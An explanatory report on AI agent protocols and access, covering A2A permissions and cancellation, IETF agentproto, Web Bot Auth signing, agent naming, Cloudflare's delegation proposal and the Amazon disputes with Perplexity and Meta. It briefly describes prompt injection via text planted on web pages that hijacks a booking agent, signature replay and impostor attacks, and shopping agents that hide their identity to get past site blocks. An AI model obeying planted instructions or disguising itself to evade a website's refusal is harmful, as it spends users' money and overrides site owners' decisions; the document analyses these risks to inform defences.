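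A2A requires servers to check permissions on every operation. A server must not show one customer's tasks to another or reveal that they exist. But each server defines its own permissions, and AGNTCY points out that these are hard to check from outside in practice. An MCP call names the tool to be used, so a gateway between two companies can compare that name with a list of permitted tools. An A2A message does not name a skill. It might contain only "Get me 14C", and the seat agent has to work out that the client wants "book seat".

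AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the client declares the skill and resources it intends to use. The server would have to treat the declaration as untrusted, so a declaration could narrow what the client may do but never widen it. If Ana's agent declared "show seat map" but was then tricked by text planted on a web page into requesting a purchase, the server would refuse. The extension would not help if the hijacked agent declared the purchase and had permission to make it. The proposal is only an illustration so far, and nobody has registered it as an A2A extension.

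### Cancelling a task

To cancel the task, Ana's agent sends a request with the task's ID. Before cancelling, the server must check that the caller has access to the task. Normally, only the client that created the task and anyone else the server's rules allow have access. Ana can cancel only through her agent. The airline is not a party to the task and does not have its ID, so it cannot use this request to stop the seat agent.

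It can also be difficult to grant only the right to cancel a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists two OAuth scopes, either of which lets a client cancel a task. Either scope also lets the client register for task updates, so neither can limit a supervisor to cancelling.

The server attempts the cancellation, but A2A does not guarantee success. Trying to cancel a task that has already ended produces an error. The server may also be unable to cancel at the task's current stage, such as after it has sent a payment, and the specification does not limit which stages a developer may exclude. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a client should expect no more updates after cancelling, "if supported", but the end of the updates does not prove that the work has ended.

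If Ana's agent repeats the cancellation request, the server may reply "task not found" because it has already cancelled and deleted the task. The server gives the same reply when a task never existed or when the caller has no access to it, so Ana's agent can't tell from this reply alone whether it prevented the purchase.

A2A gives Ana more control than an ordinary MCP tool call in two ways. After a cancellation, the A2A server returns the task's new state, whereas an MCP server sends no acknowledgement. And if Ana loses her connection, for example when her train enters a tunnel, the A2A task continues and her agent can use its ID to find it again.

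The specification's cancellation rules apply to one task on one server and do not require the server to cancel tasks it has given to other agents. Suppose Ana cancels just after the seat agent has asked the payment agent to charge her $60. The seat agent can mark its own task "canceled" while the payment agent still charges her card. Ana's agent cannot cancel the payment task, because only the seat agent and the payment agent have its ID. A well-built seat agent would pass the cancellation on, but Ana's agent cannot check that it did.

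### The record of a task

A2A gives each task a history of messages, but the server decides which messages to keep. It may drop progress reports and anything the two agents wrote before the task existed. A client that loses its connection may permanently miss updates. The specification therefore forbids clients to rely on messages for critical information. It also forbids them to assume that the server will store important messages, unless the two sides have agreed on this separately.

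The task's final state and its artifacts, here "completed" and the confirmation for seat 14C, are likely to survive longest. Even these may disappear, because servers can delete finished tasks and the specification sets no minimum period for keeping them. The timestamp for each state change is optional. Messages and artifacts have no signature field, so either operator could edit its copy before a dispute.

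Ana's agent can improve on this by keeping its own copy of every message and update. Its log would include its request for an aisle seat and the seat agent's reported price of $60. But the seat agent's operator could dispute the log, and the log would contain nothing from the payment agent.

An investigator might be able to link tasks through the context ID, a label that groups related tasks and messages. But a server may refuse a context ID that the client supplies. If the seat agent uses a different context ID with the payment agent, nothing in A2A connects the charge on Ana's card with her original request.

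### Why each agent's workings stay hidden

A2A treats the agent receiving a task as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client can see that agent's card and the task's ID and states, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This opacity is a guiding principle of the specification, under which agents cooperate using the skills they declare and the information they choose to exchange.

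The main benefit is that companies with different software can work together without revealing trade secrets. The seat agent's operator can replace its model or rewrite its instructions without any change to Ana's agent, as long as the card and the messages follow the same rules. Opacity can also protect Ana, because her agent does not have to share her calendar or other bookings, which the seat agent does not need.

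But nobody outside the operator can tell why the seat agent picked 14C. It may have been the best seat available, the operator may earn a commission on seats with extra legroom, or a planted instruction may have misled the model. All three cases produce the same sequence of states and the same artifact. Ana's agent could ask for an explanation but couldn't check the answer. To find out more, an investigator needs the operator's internal logs, and A2A doesn't require the operator to keep any.

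A server could report that it had passed part of a task to the payment agent, and give the new task's ID, without revealing its own reasoning or instructions. Ana's agent could then try to cancel the payment as well, if the payment agent granted it access. A developer could add this information through A2A's extensions, but the basic task format has no field for it.

### Earlier agent languages and rival protocols

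Computer scientists designed languages for software agents decades before today's AI models. In KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), from the early 1990s, each message began with a performative, a word for the kind of act it performed, such as "ask-one" or "tell". FIPA, a standards group founded in 1996, also used performatives in its Agent Communication Language. An agent sent "cancel" to tell the receiver that it no longer intended the receiver to carry out an action. Under FIPA's rules for requests, the requesting agent could cancel at any time, and the other agent replied either that it had ended the interaction or that the cancellation had failed. Cancelling therefore did not guarantee a stop, and it covered only the two agents in the conversation. Help Net Security's *Building the missing layers for an internet of agents* (2025) reports that Cisco Research has proposed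 reviving performatives in a new layer above HTTP, so that an agent can tell a request from an update before it interprets the content.

A2A also had a close competitor, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), from IBM's BeeAI project. In the IBM guide *AIエージェント・プロトコルとは*, Caballar and Stryker describe an ACP server as a single web address for several agents. The server passes each task to the right agent. According to AI Central, ACP had merged into A2A by August 2025.

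The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) connects agents as equals, without fixed clients and servers. Caballar and Stryker describe three layers. The first handles encryption and identity. It uses decentralized identifiers, which let an agent prove who it is without one central registry. Agents use the second layer to negotiate how they will communicate and the third to describe what they can do. ANP prescribes a way to identify agents, whereas A2A lets each server choose from existing kinds of credentials.

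### The IETF's agentproto meeting

In January 2026 a group at the IETF was preparing a working group on agent communication. According to Raggett, it planned a description of the overall framework, a protocol for long-lived sessions, and a protocol for agents to collaborate on tasks. Forkast reported that by July the proposal, now called agentproto, covered only the framework and the session protocol. IETF records show that 368 people attended a meeting in Vienna on 23 July to discuss whether to set up the group.

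The proposed session protocol would sit below A2A and MCP and keep track of an exchange that involves several agents and survives interruptions. Its supporters gave the example of a business trip with the instruction "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", which requires a cancellation to reach only some agents in a chain. They argued that HTTP cannot do this because it treats each request separately. They left identity and authorization to existing IETF groups, and the question of how agents find each other to another proposed group, DAWN. Forkast reported that DAWN's proposal was deferred that week.

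The attendees supported forming a working group much more than they supported its initial scope. In a show of hands, 154 people wanted to form the group and 51 did not, and 158 thought the IETF was the right place for the work while 30 did not. Thirty-eight considered the initial scope correct, 124 did not, and 40 had no opinion. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) are a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI tool from the note-takers' text. They give no single reason for the rejection, and the comments in them conflict.

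Several speakers wanted a simpler design. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of primitives needed for agents to communicate. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework. He also worried that agents would have to pass complicated authorization information along the chain, although nobody had shown that they could do so safely. Ted Hardie wanted to replace sessions with passing context between several parties. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A would rebuild their protocols on an IETF layer when both already handled sessions and context.

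Others thought the proposal left out too much. Pamela Dingle said that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that credentials expire, so an audit months later needs a lasting record of who owned the agent. Altanai Bisht objected to the charter excluding the security of agents' behaviour, arguing that the protocol could at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse. Mike Blanche found the term "agent" very unclear, even though *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) had defined it as autonomous, adaptive software that uses AI models to complete a task.

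A show of hands at the IETF is not binding. The chairs planned to confirm the result and revise the scope on a new mailing list, and Suresh Krishnan asked for a deadline so that the discussion would not fade. The July meeting created no working group, and the November 2026 meeting has not yet taken place. Among attendees, 137 offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols.

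## Signed requests and agent names: proving who is calling

MCP and A2A give an airline little proof of whose software is calling. The User-Agent header, in which the calling software names itself, doesn't prove identity because any scraper can copy the name of a well-known assistant. Honest operators can also have reasons to let their agents send a misleading name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes an agent that drives the Chromium browser and may need to call itself Chromium so that pages display correctly, even though its operator wants websites to know which agent it is.

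Websites can also compare the sender's network address with a list that the operator publishes. But an operator that rents cloud computers uses addresses that belong to the cloud company. Buying its own block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. The operator could instead agree on a secret key with each website. This works for a few partners, but no operator could do it with every website its agents might visit.

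Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their document specifies Web Bot Auth, a way for agents to sign requests so that any website can check them, even if it has never dealt with the operator before. It is still an Internet-Draft, but an IETF working group has adopted it, so it is further along than a draft submitted by one person. The group's first version came out on 1 September 2026.

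### How Web Bot Auth works

Suppose Ana's agent wants to open the airline's seat map.

1. The agent's operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent's software prepares the request and adds a line called Signature-Agent, which gives the operator's domain.
3. The software lists the parts of the request that it will sign. It adds a creation time, an expiry time, the label "web-bot-auth" and a key identifier, which is a SHA-256 hash of the public key.
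4. It signs all of this with the private key and sends the request with the list and the signature attached.
5. The airline reads the Signature-Agent line. If it doesn't have the operator's keys yet, it fetches the directory over HTTPS and keeps a copy for later requests.
6. The airline picks the key that matches the identifier, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the times.

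The check has three possible results. The request is "verified" if everything matches and "invalid" if the signature or the times are wrong. It is "unverified" if the airline could not get the key, perhaps because the operator's directory was down. Meunier and Major advise websites to distinguish "invalid" from "unverified", since a failed download proves nothing about the sender.

The airline also has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored keys by identifier alone, an impostor could publish a key on his own domain and send one request so that the airline saves the key. He could then sign a second request with the same key but name Ana's operator in the Signature-Agent line. The airline would find the key in its store, verify the signature, and blame Ana's operator for whatever the impostor does. The operator could not detect this, because the airline would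 never contact the operator's directory.

An agent can follow the draft and still sign very little of its request:

| Part | Must the agent sign it? | What signing it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's host name | Yes, or else the full address | Reuse of the signature at another website |
| The Signature-Agent line | Yes | Moving the signature to another operator's name |
| Creation and expiry times | Yes | Use after the expiry time |
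| The method, such as "read" or "submit" | Recommended | Turning a request to read into a request to submit |
| The path or full address | Recommended | Reuse on another page of the same website |
| The body, through a digest | No | Changes to the submitted data, such as the seat number |
| A nonce, or one-off value | No | A second use, if the airline keeps track of nonces |

If the software signs only the required parts of Ana's seat-map request, the signature would also be valid for a request to book a seat. Anyone who saw the first request could use its signature to make a booking until the signature expired. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, which is a long time for a purchase. HTTPS hides requests from eavesdroppers on the network, but a proxy or careless logging could still expose them. If the software also signs the method, the full address and a digest of the body, a thief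 can only repeat the same request.

The body digest is optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and computing a digest would force agents to hold data in memory that they could otherwise send as they go. An airline's booking site has good reason to be stricter, and can refuse a request and ask for a new signature that covers more parts of it or includes a nonce.

To use nonces, the airline has to remember each one until its signature expires. At a million signed requests a day, it would have to remember a million nonces if signatures expired after 24 hours, but only about 700 if they expired after one minute. The airline's servers must also share the list of nonces, or a thief could use one signature at two servers simultaneously.

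### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key signed certain parts of the request, and that the address in the Signature-Agent line publishes the matching public key. According to the draft, it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. It also does not identify the user, so the airline would see the same operator's address for Ana and for every other customer.

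TinyFish argues that if a request doesn't show what the agent was permitted to do, logs can't be used to work it out later. When only one customer record needs changing, an agent allowed to update just that record sends the same request as an agent allowed to update all of them. Similarly, a signed booking for $530 looks the same whether Ana's limit was $500 or $1,000.

A signature also doesn't show that an operator behaves well. An operator that the airline has blocked can buy a new domain name and publish new keys there. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. Signatures are therefore much more useful for admitting known agents than for keeping out bad ones. An impostor can't sign as an operator on the airline's approved list without that operator's key.

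Two companies can sign the same request. If Ana's agent works through a browser that another company runs in the cloud, the browser's signature can cover the agent's signature as well. This records that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to other documents.

The draft defines no way to revoke a key. If someone steals the operator's private key, the operator can delete the matching public key from its directory, but websites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire. In the draft's sample directory, a copy lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes limit how long a copied signature can be used, but they don't stop someone who has the private key from making new signatures.

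Many services would also have to start checking who is calling. Sharif's *Agent Identity Framework* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replay. Sharif is from a security company and promotes his own framework to fill this gap, so an independent count would be useful.

### Names tied to domains: DNSid and Agent Name Service

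Web Bot Auth lets an operator identify itself by an address where it publishes keys. Two other projects would give agents names. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of them, DNSid, which would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name and backed by cryptographic proof. Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-registry company Identity Digital, has submitted the design to the IETF. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's TCP/IP protocol, joined its advisory council in July 2026.

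DNSid builds on existing domains, so the operator of Ana's agent could use the domain it already has through an ordinary registrar. But the agent's name then depends on the operator keeping that domain. If the operator stops paying for it, someone else may be able to register it. A registry could suspend the domain to stop one bad agent, but this would also take down any website and email on the same domain. A domain name also may not reveal who is responsible for the agent, since public registration records often hide the owner.

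The Linux Foundation's Agent Name Service (ANS) involves a separate registration step. In the Agent Name Service that Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed in 2025, an operator applies to a registration authority. After the authority checks the application, the operator receives a certificate that ties the agent's name to a public key. The name includes the agent's provider, capabilities and version. The authority withdraws a name by revoking the certificate, but this affects only services that check for revoked certificates, and the operator's software can keep running.

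An airline that has blocked a named agent could recognise it if it returned under the same name. But neither project would show that the agent is working for Ana or that she agreed to pay $60 for a seat.

### What exactly is identified?

Digital-identity consultant Heather Flanagan gives several reasons for identifying agents in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), and each requires different information. An investigator settling who pays for a mistake needs to know which parties took part and what authority each had. An airline that wants to offer agents a faster way to get prices may only need to know that the caller is software.

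She reports that two working groups at IETF 127 in San Francisco discussed a confusion in OAuth's client identifiers. Engineers have often failed to separate the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. Sharif's framework also distinguishes the instance that sends a request, the implementation (the code and model it runs), and the principal who authorised it. It requires two simultaneous instances of one implementation to have separate identities.

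The difference matters if the seat agent runs as forty copies and one of them is holding and releasing seats every second. With one key for all forty, the airline can't tell which copy is at fault. Separate keys would let the airline refuse only that copy. But a copy that exists for only a few seconds has no history, so the airline would still need to know the operator to decide whether to trust it. Web Bot Auth advises an operator to use separate keys and directories for agents it wants to tell apart, which leaves the choice to the operator.

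Flanagan also points out that a service can sometimes check authority without knowing who granted it. A cinema usher, for example, checks a ticket without asking who bought it. Similarly, an airline could let an agent redeem a prepaid seat voucher without learning Ana's name, although it needs her name for the flight itself.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation (TAD), a framework for telling apart people who use the same agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents the agent as an intermediary that hides the user from the website. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, explains that the paper concentrates on agents that don't run on the user's device, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's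 dots. The paper's main principle is that users and websites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them.

In Cloudflare's example of Ezra, the human assistant with four clients, the bank's only remedy for one client's password guessing is to ban her. Biometric Update describes four levels of user identification, each of which would give the bank a different choice:

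| Level | What the website receives | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information about the user | Ban Ezra and all four clients |
| Session | An identifier for one agent instance during one session | End that session, though the client can start another |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Refuse that client whenever Ezra returns for them |
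| Unique | A third-party identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Recognise the client even if they hire another assistant |

A website would choose the level according to the risk. The airline might let Ana's agent search for flights at the "nothing" level and ask for the "account" level before it books one. A stable identifier would also let honest customers build a good reputation, even though their agents look like any other automated traffic.

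The framework also requires operators to act when a website reports an abusive user, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it lists an agent or operator as verified. This duty is consistent with a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, in which 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud. But people sometimes report legitimate email as spam, and an operator that acted on every report from a website could similarly cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

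Cloudflare already offers its own customers a narrower version of this control, the Hashed User ID. Its Account Abuse Protection product, which is in early access, marks logins and sign-ups that come from personal agents. The website can apply a firewall rule to a hash that stands for one user. If Ana's airline account is used to guess discount codes, the airline can block that account without blocking others who use the same agent. Ana could still try to open another account, and the rule does little for a website where people buy without logging in.

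The same input always gives the same hash, so a website that receives a hashed account identifier can still follow the account over time. If the hash is computed from an email address without a secret key, anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

TAD is not yet a protocol. Its coalition intends to examine existing protocols and take well-defined problems to the IETF, but has given no timetable. Rijo notes that the coalition's members were unnamed at the launch. Although the name refers to delegation, the four levels only describe how well the website knows the user. Even at the "unique" level, the airline would not learn about Ana's $500 limit. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity doubt that tight permissions would be enough, because consumers may prefer an agent without restrictions to one that keeps asking.

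### Tracking people across websites

Flanagan worries most that identifiers meant to establish trust in agents will let companies connect a person's activities on different websites. Agents could make this tracking more revealing than it is today. A browsing history might show that someone looked at several airlines, while her instructions to an agent might show that she needs a flight suited to a medical condition, has a fixed budget, and is travelling to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about.

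Web Bot Auth avoids part of the problem by identifying software. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track them, and suggest keys that represent a company, a role or a type of bot instead. With TAD, websites choose the level, and a shop that wants to know its customers may ask for a higher one than the risk requires, though TAD's supporters can reply that most visits would need only the lower levels.

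Another reply is to use pseudonyms. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare's identity service gives a user a permanent web address to assign to agents and lets the user stay pseudonymous. A pseudonym protects Ana much less if she uses it everywhere. The airline needs her name to issue a ticket, and it could tell every other website she visits that the pseudonym is hers.

A different pseudonym for each website would work better. The operator could compute Ana's identifier as

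identifier = hash(secret key, Ana's account, website),

so that the airline sees the same value on every visit and her clinic sees another. Without the secret key, the two can't use these values to match her. OpenID Connect already has an option of this kind. TAD's "account" level could use it too, although the operator would still see where Ana's agent goes. The "unique" level is harder to reconcile with privacy, since a credential that lets websites recognise a person everywhere can also let them compare notes.

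Cloudflare is also developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. A website that has good reason to believe a user is human would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser would present to other websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, PACT is designed to prevent websites from tracking users, but nobody has announced when it will be available. The trade-off is that if a bank can't link a token to earlier visits, it can't use the token to recognize someone who tried to guess passwords there last week.

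### Gatekeepers, small operators and commercial interests

Anyone can publish a key and sign requests, but Cloudflare decides which agents get its verified status. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that the programme is centralised. Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic goes quiet. Biometric Update reports that the directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. As a baseline, Cloudflare advises most websites to allow the agents it has verified, so its decisions can affect an agent's access to many websites at once.

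Cloudflare can reply that a website needs some way to judge callers it doesn't know, since a signature doesn't show good behaviour. Agent Community accepts that the programme provides quality control for Cloudflare's customers. The protocol also works without the programme, because a website can check signatures on its own servers and keep its own list of approved operators. Other organisations could publish competing lists, but most small websites have little time to compare them and will probably keep their provider's default.

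The traffic threshold is hardest on small operators. Suppose Ana's neighbour writes an agent that books two flights a year for his family. He can sign its requests for almost nothing instead of buying a block of network addresses. But his agent may never send enough traffic to qualify for verified status, and TAD's plan to require evidence of controls over users would add work that large companies can handle more easily. An agent that runs on its owner's computer has no separate operator to provide that evidence.

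Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is no evidence against the sender, and that an unverifiable request should go through the website's usual bot checks. That protects the neighbour only if websites follow the advice. If verified agents get in at once while others face puzzles and delays, he is at a disadvantage even though no website has formally banned him. (Amazon's blocking of shopping agents raises the separate question of whether a website may refuse an agent that it can identify.)

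The companies behind these proposals would profit from them. Cloudflare helps write the protocol, runs the directory of verified agents and sells the firewall that applies it. Its wallet for agents, announced in 2026, links an agent's optional identity to the owner's Cloudflare account. Tools for Humanity provides one of the credentials that would satisfy TAD's highest level. Identity Digital runs domain registries, so it could gain if every agent needed a domain name. Cloudflare argues that websites can no longer simply block intermediaries because most traffic will soon come from agents, but Rijo notes that Cloudflare's paper gives neither a figure for current agent traffic nor a date by which agents will make up the majority.

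A commercial interest doesn't make a protocol bad, and companies that handle a lot of traffic know the problem well. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's paper, argues that if websites lock out agents that follow the rules, people will use agents that don't. The open parts are the easiest to accept because any engineer can test a signature without Cloudflare's help. The verified directory deserves more scrutiny because an operator that Cloudflare rejects has to persuade websites one at a time to accept its agents.

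## Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta: who may admit an agent

A website that knows whose agent is visiting still has to decide whether to admit it. Amazon has fought with Perplexity and Meta over whether to admit their agents, which shop in its store through customers' accounts. The customers had asked for this help, but Amazon had not agreed to it, and neither agent identified itself to Amazon.

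### Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. It runs on the user's computer, like Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In November 2025 Amazon demanded by letter that Perplexity keep Comet out of the store. It also sued on 4 November under the federal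 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

Much of the dispute concerns the User-Agent header, where Perplexity chose not to show when the Assistant was active. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still admitted customers who used Comet by hand. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the header after Amazon first blocked the agent. Either way, an operator that expects to be refused has a good reason not to identify its agent.

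The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to stop customers from using Comet because AI agents don't look at advertisements. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages, whereas the Assistant moves through the store by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

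On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) concludes that an agent may break the law by continuing to enter accounts on a site that prohibits it, even with the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

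### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's servers. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned as follows for the court:

1. "Whoever" covers people and companies. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it cannot itself be the one who accesses a computer.
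2. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The user's browser fetched the pages, and Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer.
3. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The user enters them, with the Assistant's help.
4. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also expose its own customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

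Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable. Power Ventures combined a user's contacts from several social networks on one page and caused messages to go out through Facebook even after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Smith answered that the court in that case had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

The distinction is narrow, because Perplexity's servers may determine almost every click after a user types only "buy batteries". Smith left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself counted as entering Amazon's servers. His ruling covers only the meaning of "access" under the two anti-hacking laws. Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service, and the court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the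 Assistant's actions in other ways.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that its reputation could suffer because the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but Smith considered this harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court refused and left the August ruling in place (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, Eslinger, 2026).

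In the latest ruling, the judge cut parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Amazon has not yet proved those claims.

### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a personal agent that can send emails, fill in forms and shop. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and Meta had declined.

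Amazon complains that Meta never said Muse would use the store and that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Meta had disclosed the lack of identification at launch, in an engineering post explaining that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* explains that Muse controls a real Chromium browser, so its visits look like an ordinary customer's in the website's records. Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

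The companies' statements about passwords can both be true. Amazon says that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials". Meta said in its launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, that credentials go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. This design makes it harder for a planted instruction to trick the model into revealing a password, but the login still gives Muse access to the whole account. An OAuth token limited to searching and buying would not let Muse read old orders.

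Meta says it has other safeguards. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends online. Meta operates both controls, so Amazon has to rely on Meta's word that they work.

The August ruling may protect Meta less than Perplexity. Comet's requests came from the user's own computer, which was central to Smith's reasoning. Muse runs in a virtual machine rather than on the user's device, so Amazon could argue that Meta's own equipment accesses Amazon's servers. No court has ruled on this argument. By late September Amazon was in direct talks with Meta and would not comment on possible legal action.

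In its notice, Amazon relies for now on its Conditions of Use, which are a contract with the shopper. Meta has not agreed to them, so they bind the shopper and not Meta, although all of Amazon's complaints are about Meta.

### Who decides whether an agent gets in?

Amazon says the website decides whether to admit an agent. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, and argued that such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. On this view, an airline can turn away Ana's agent even if Ana has given it her password. The airline has practical reasons to want that power, because it pays for the servers, handles the complaint when an agent books the wrong flight, and can't inspect how the agent's operator stores passwords.

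Amazon says its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. That is consistent with Hendrickson's argument, though a brand has to know about the agent before it can opt out. Amazon also sells advertising and offers its own shopping assistants, so a right to refuse any agent would let it keep out competitors as well as unsafe software.

Perplexity believes that a user's delegate should have the user's access. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, defended "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". Ana, for example, can already visit the airline's site with any browser or ask a friend to book for her. On the narrower legal question, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity and urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth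 Circuit vacates injunction against Perplexity's AI agents*.

But Ana can only pass on the access that she has. If the airline's terms allow her to hold two seats, her agent can't claim a right to hold two hundred. An agent can also use the same access much more heavily, because it can run more searches in a minute than Ana would in a year. And Ana can consent to the use of her own data and money, but not to the use of the airline's servers or the seats that other passengers want.

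A more workable position treats these as two separate permissions. Ana decides whom the agent acts for and how much it may spend. The airline decides which parts of its service are open to agents and on what conditions. The agent needs both permissions to buy a ticket. The Power Ventures case is consistent with this position, since the company could reasonably have taken users' consent as permission until Facebook told it to stop. So is the August ruling, which treats the user as the one who enters the store but leaves Amazon free to set terms for users.

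Separating the permissions doesn't settle how far a website may go in refusing agents. An airline could open its fares to only one favoured agent, and Ana's permission would then be of little use. Infosecurity Magazine accepts that platforms may set their own rules but points out that, without a shared protocol, every developer has to build a separate arrangement for each platform.

### Robots.txt

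The oldest way for a website to publish its wishes is robots.txt, which dates from 1994. It is a plain text file at the top level of the site. An airline's file might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
```

With these lines, a site asks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away entirely and every other crawler to avoid the booking pages. Compliance is voluntary. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* explains that the large search engines have consistently obeyed such files, which has kept the damage from other crawlers tolerable. Search engines benefit from good relations with websites, but operators who want to scrape as much data as possible have no such incentive and often ignore the file.

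On 22 September 2026, Amazon's robots.txt disallowed the entire site for 99 named agents. Search Engine Journal found three of Meta's crawlers on the list. Muse was not on it, because Meta's documentation gives no user-agent name for it. Amazon could address Muse only through its general rules for unnamed crawlers, which close the cart, sign-in and account pages but leave the product pages open. If Amazon extended those rules to the whole store, it would also turn away crawlers it wants, such as those of a new search engine, and Muse could still ignore the file.

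Robots.txt also can't express most of what an airline would want to tell an agent. It can close a page, but it can't permit an agent to fill in a form while requiring a person to approve the payment. Several newer files cover other parts of the problem:

| File or signal | What the website states |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which pages crawlers should leave alone |
| llms.txt | Where language models can find short, readable versions of its pages |
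| AIPref and TDMRep | Whether others may use its content for purposes such as AI training |
| ai.txt | Which uses of particular pages or elements it accepts, such as indexing or summarising |
| agent-permissions.json | What agents may click or submit, how often, and when a person must approve |

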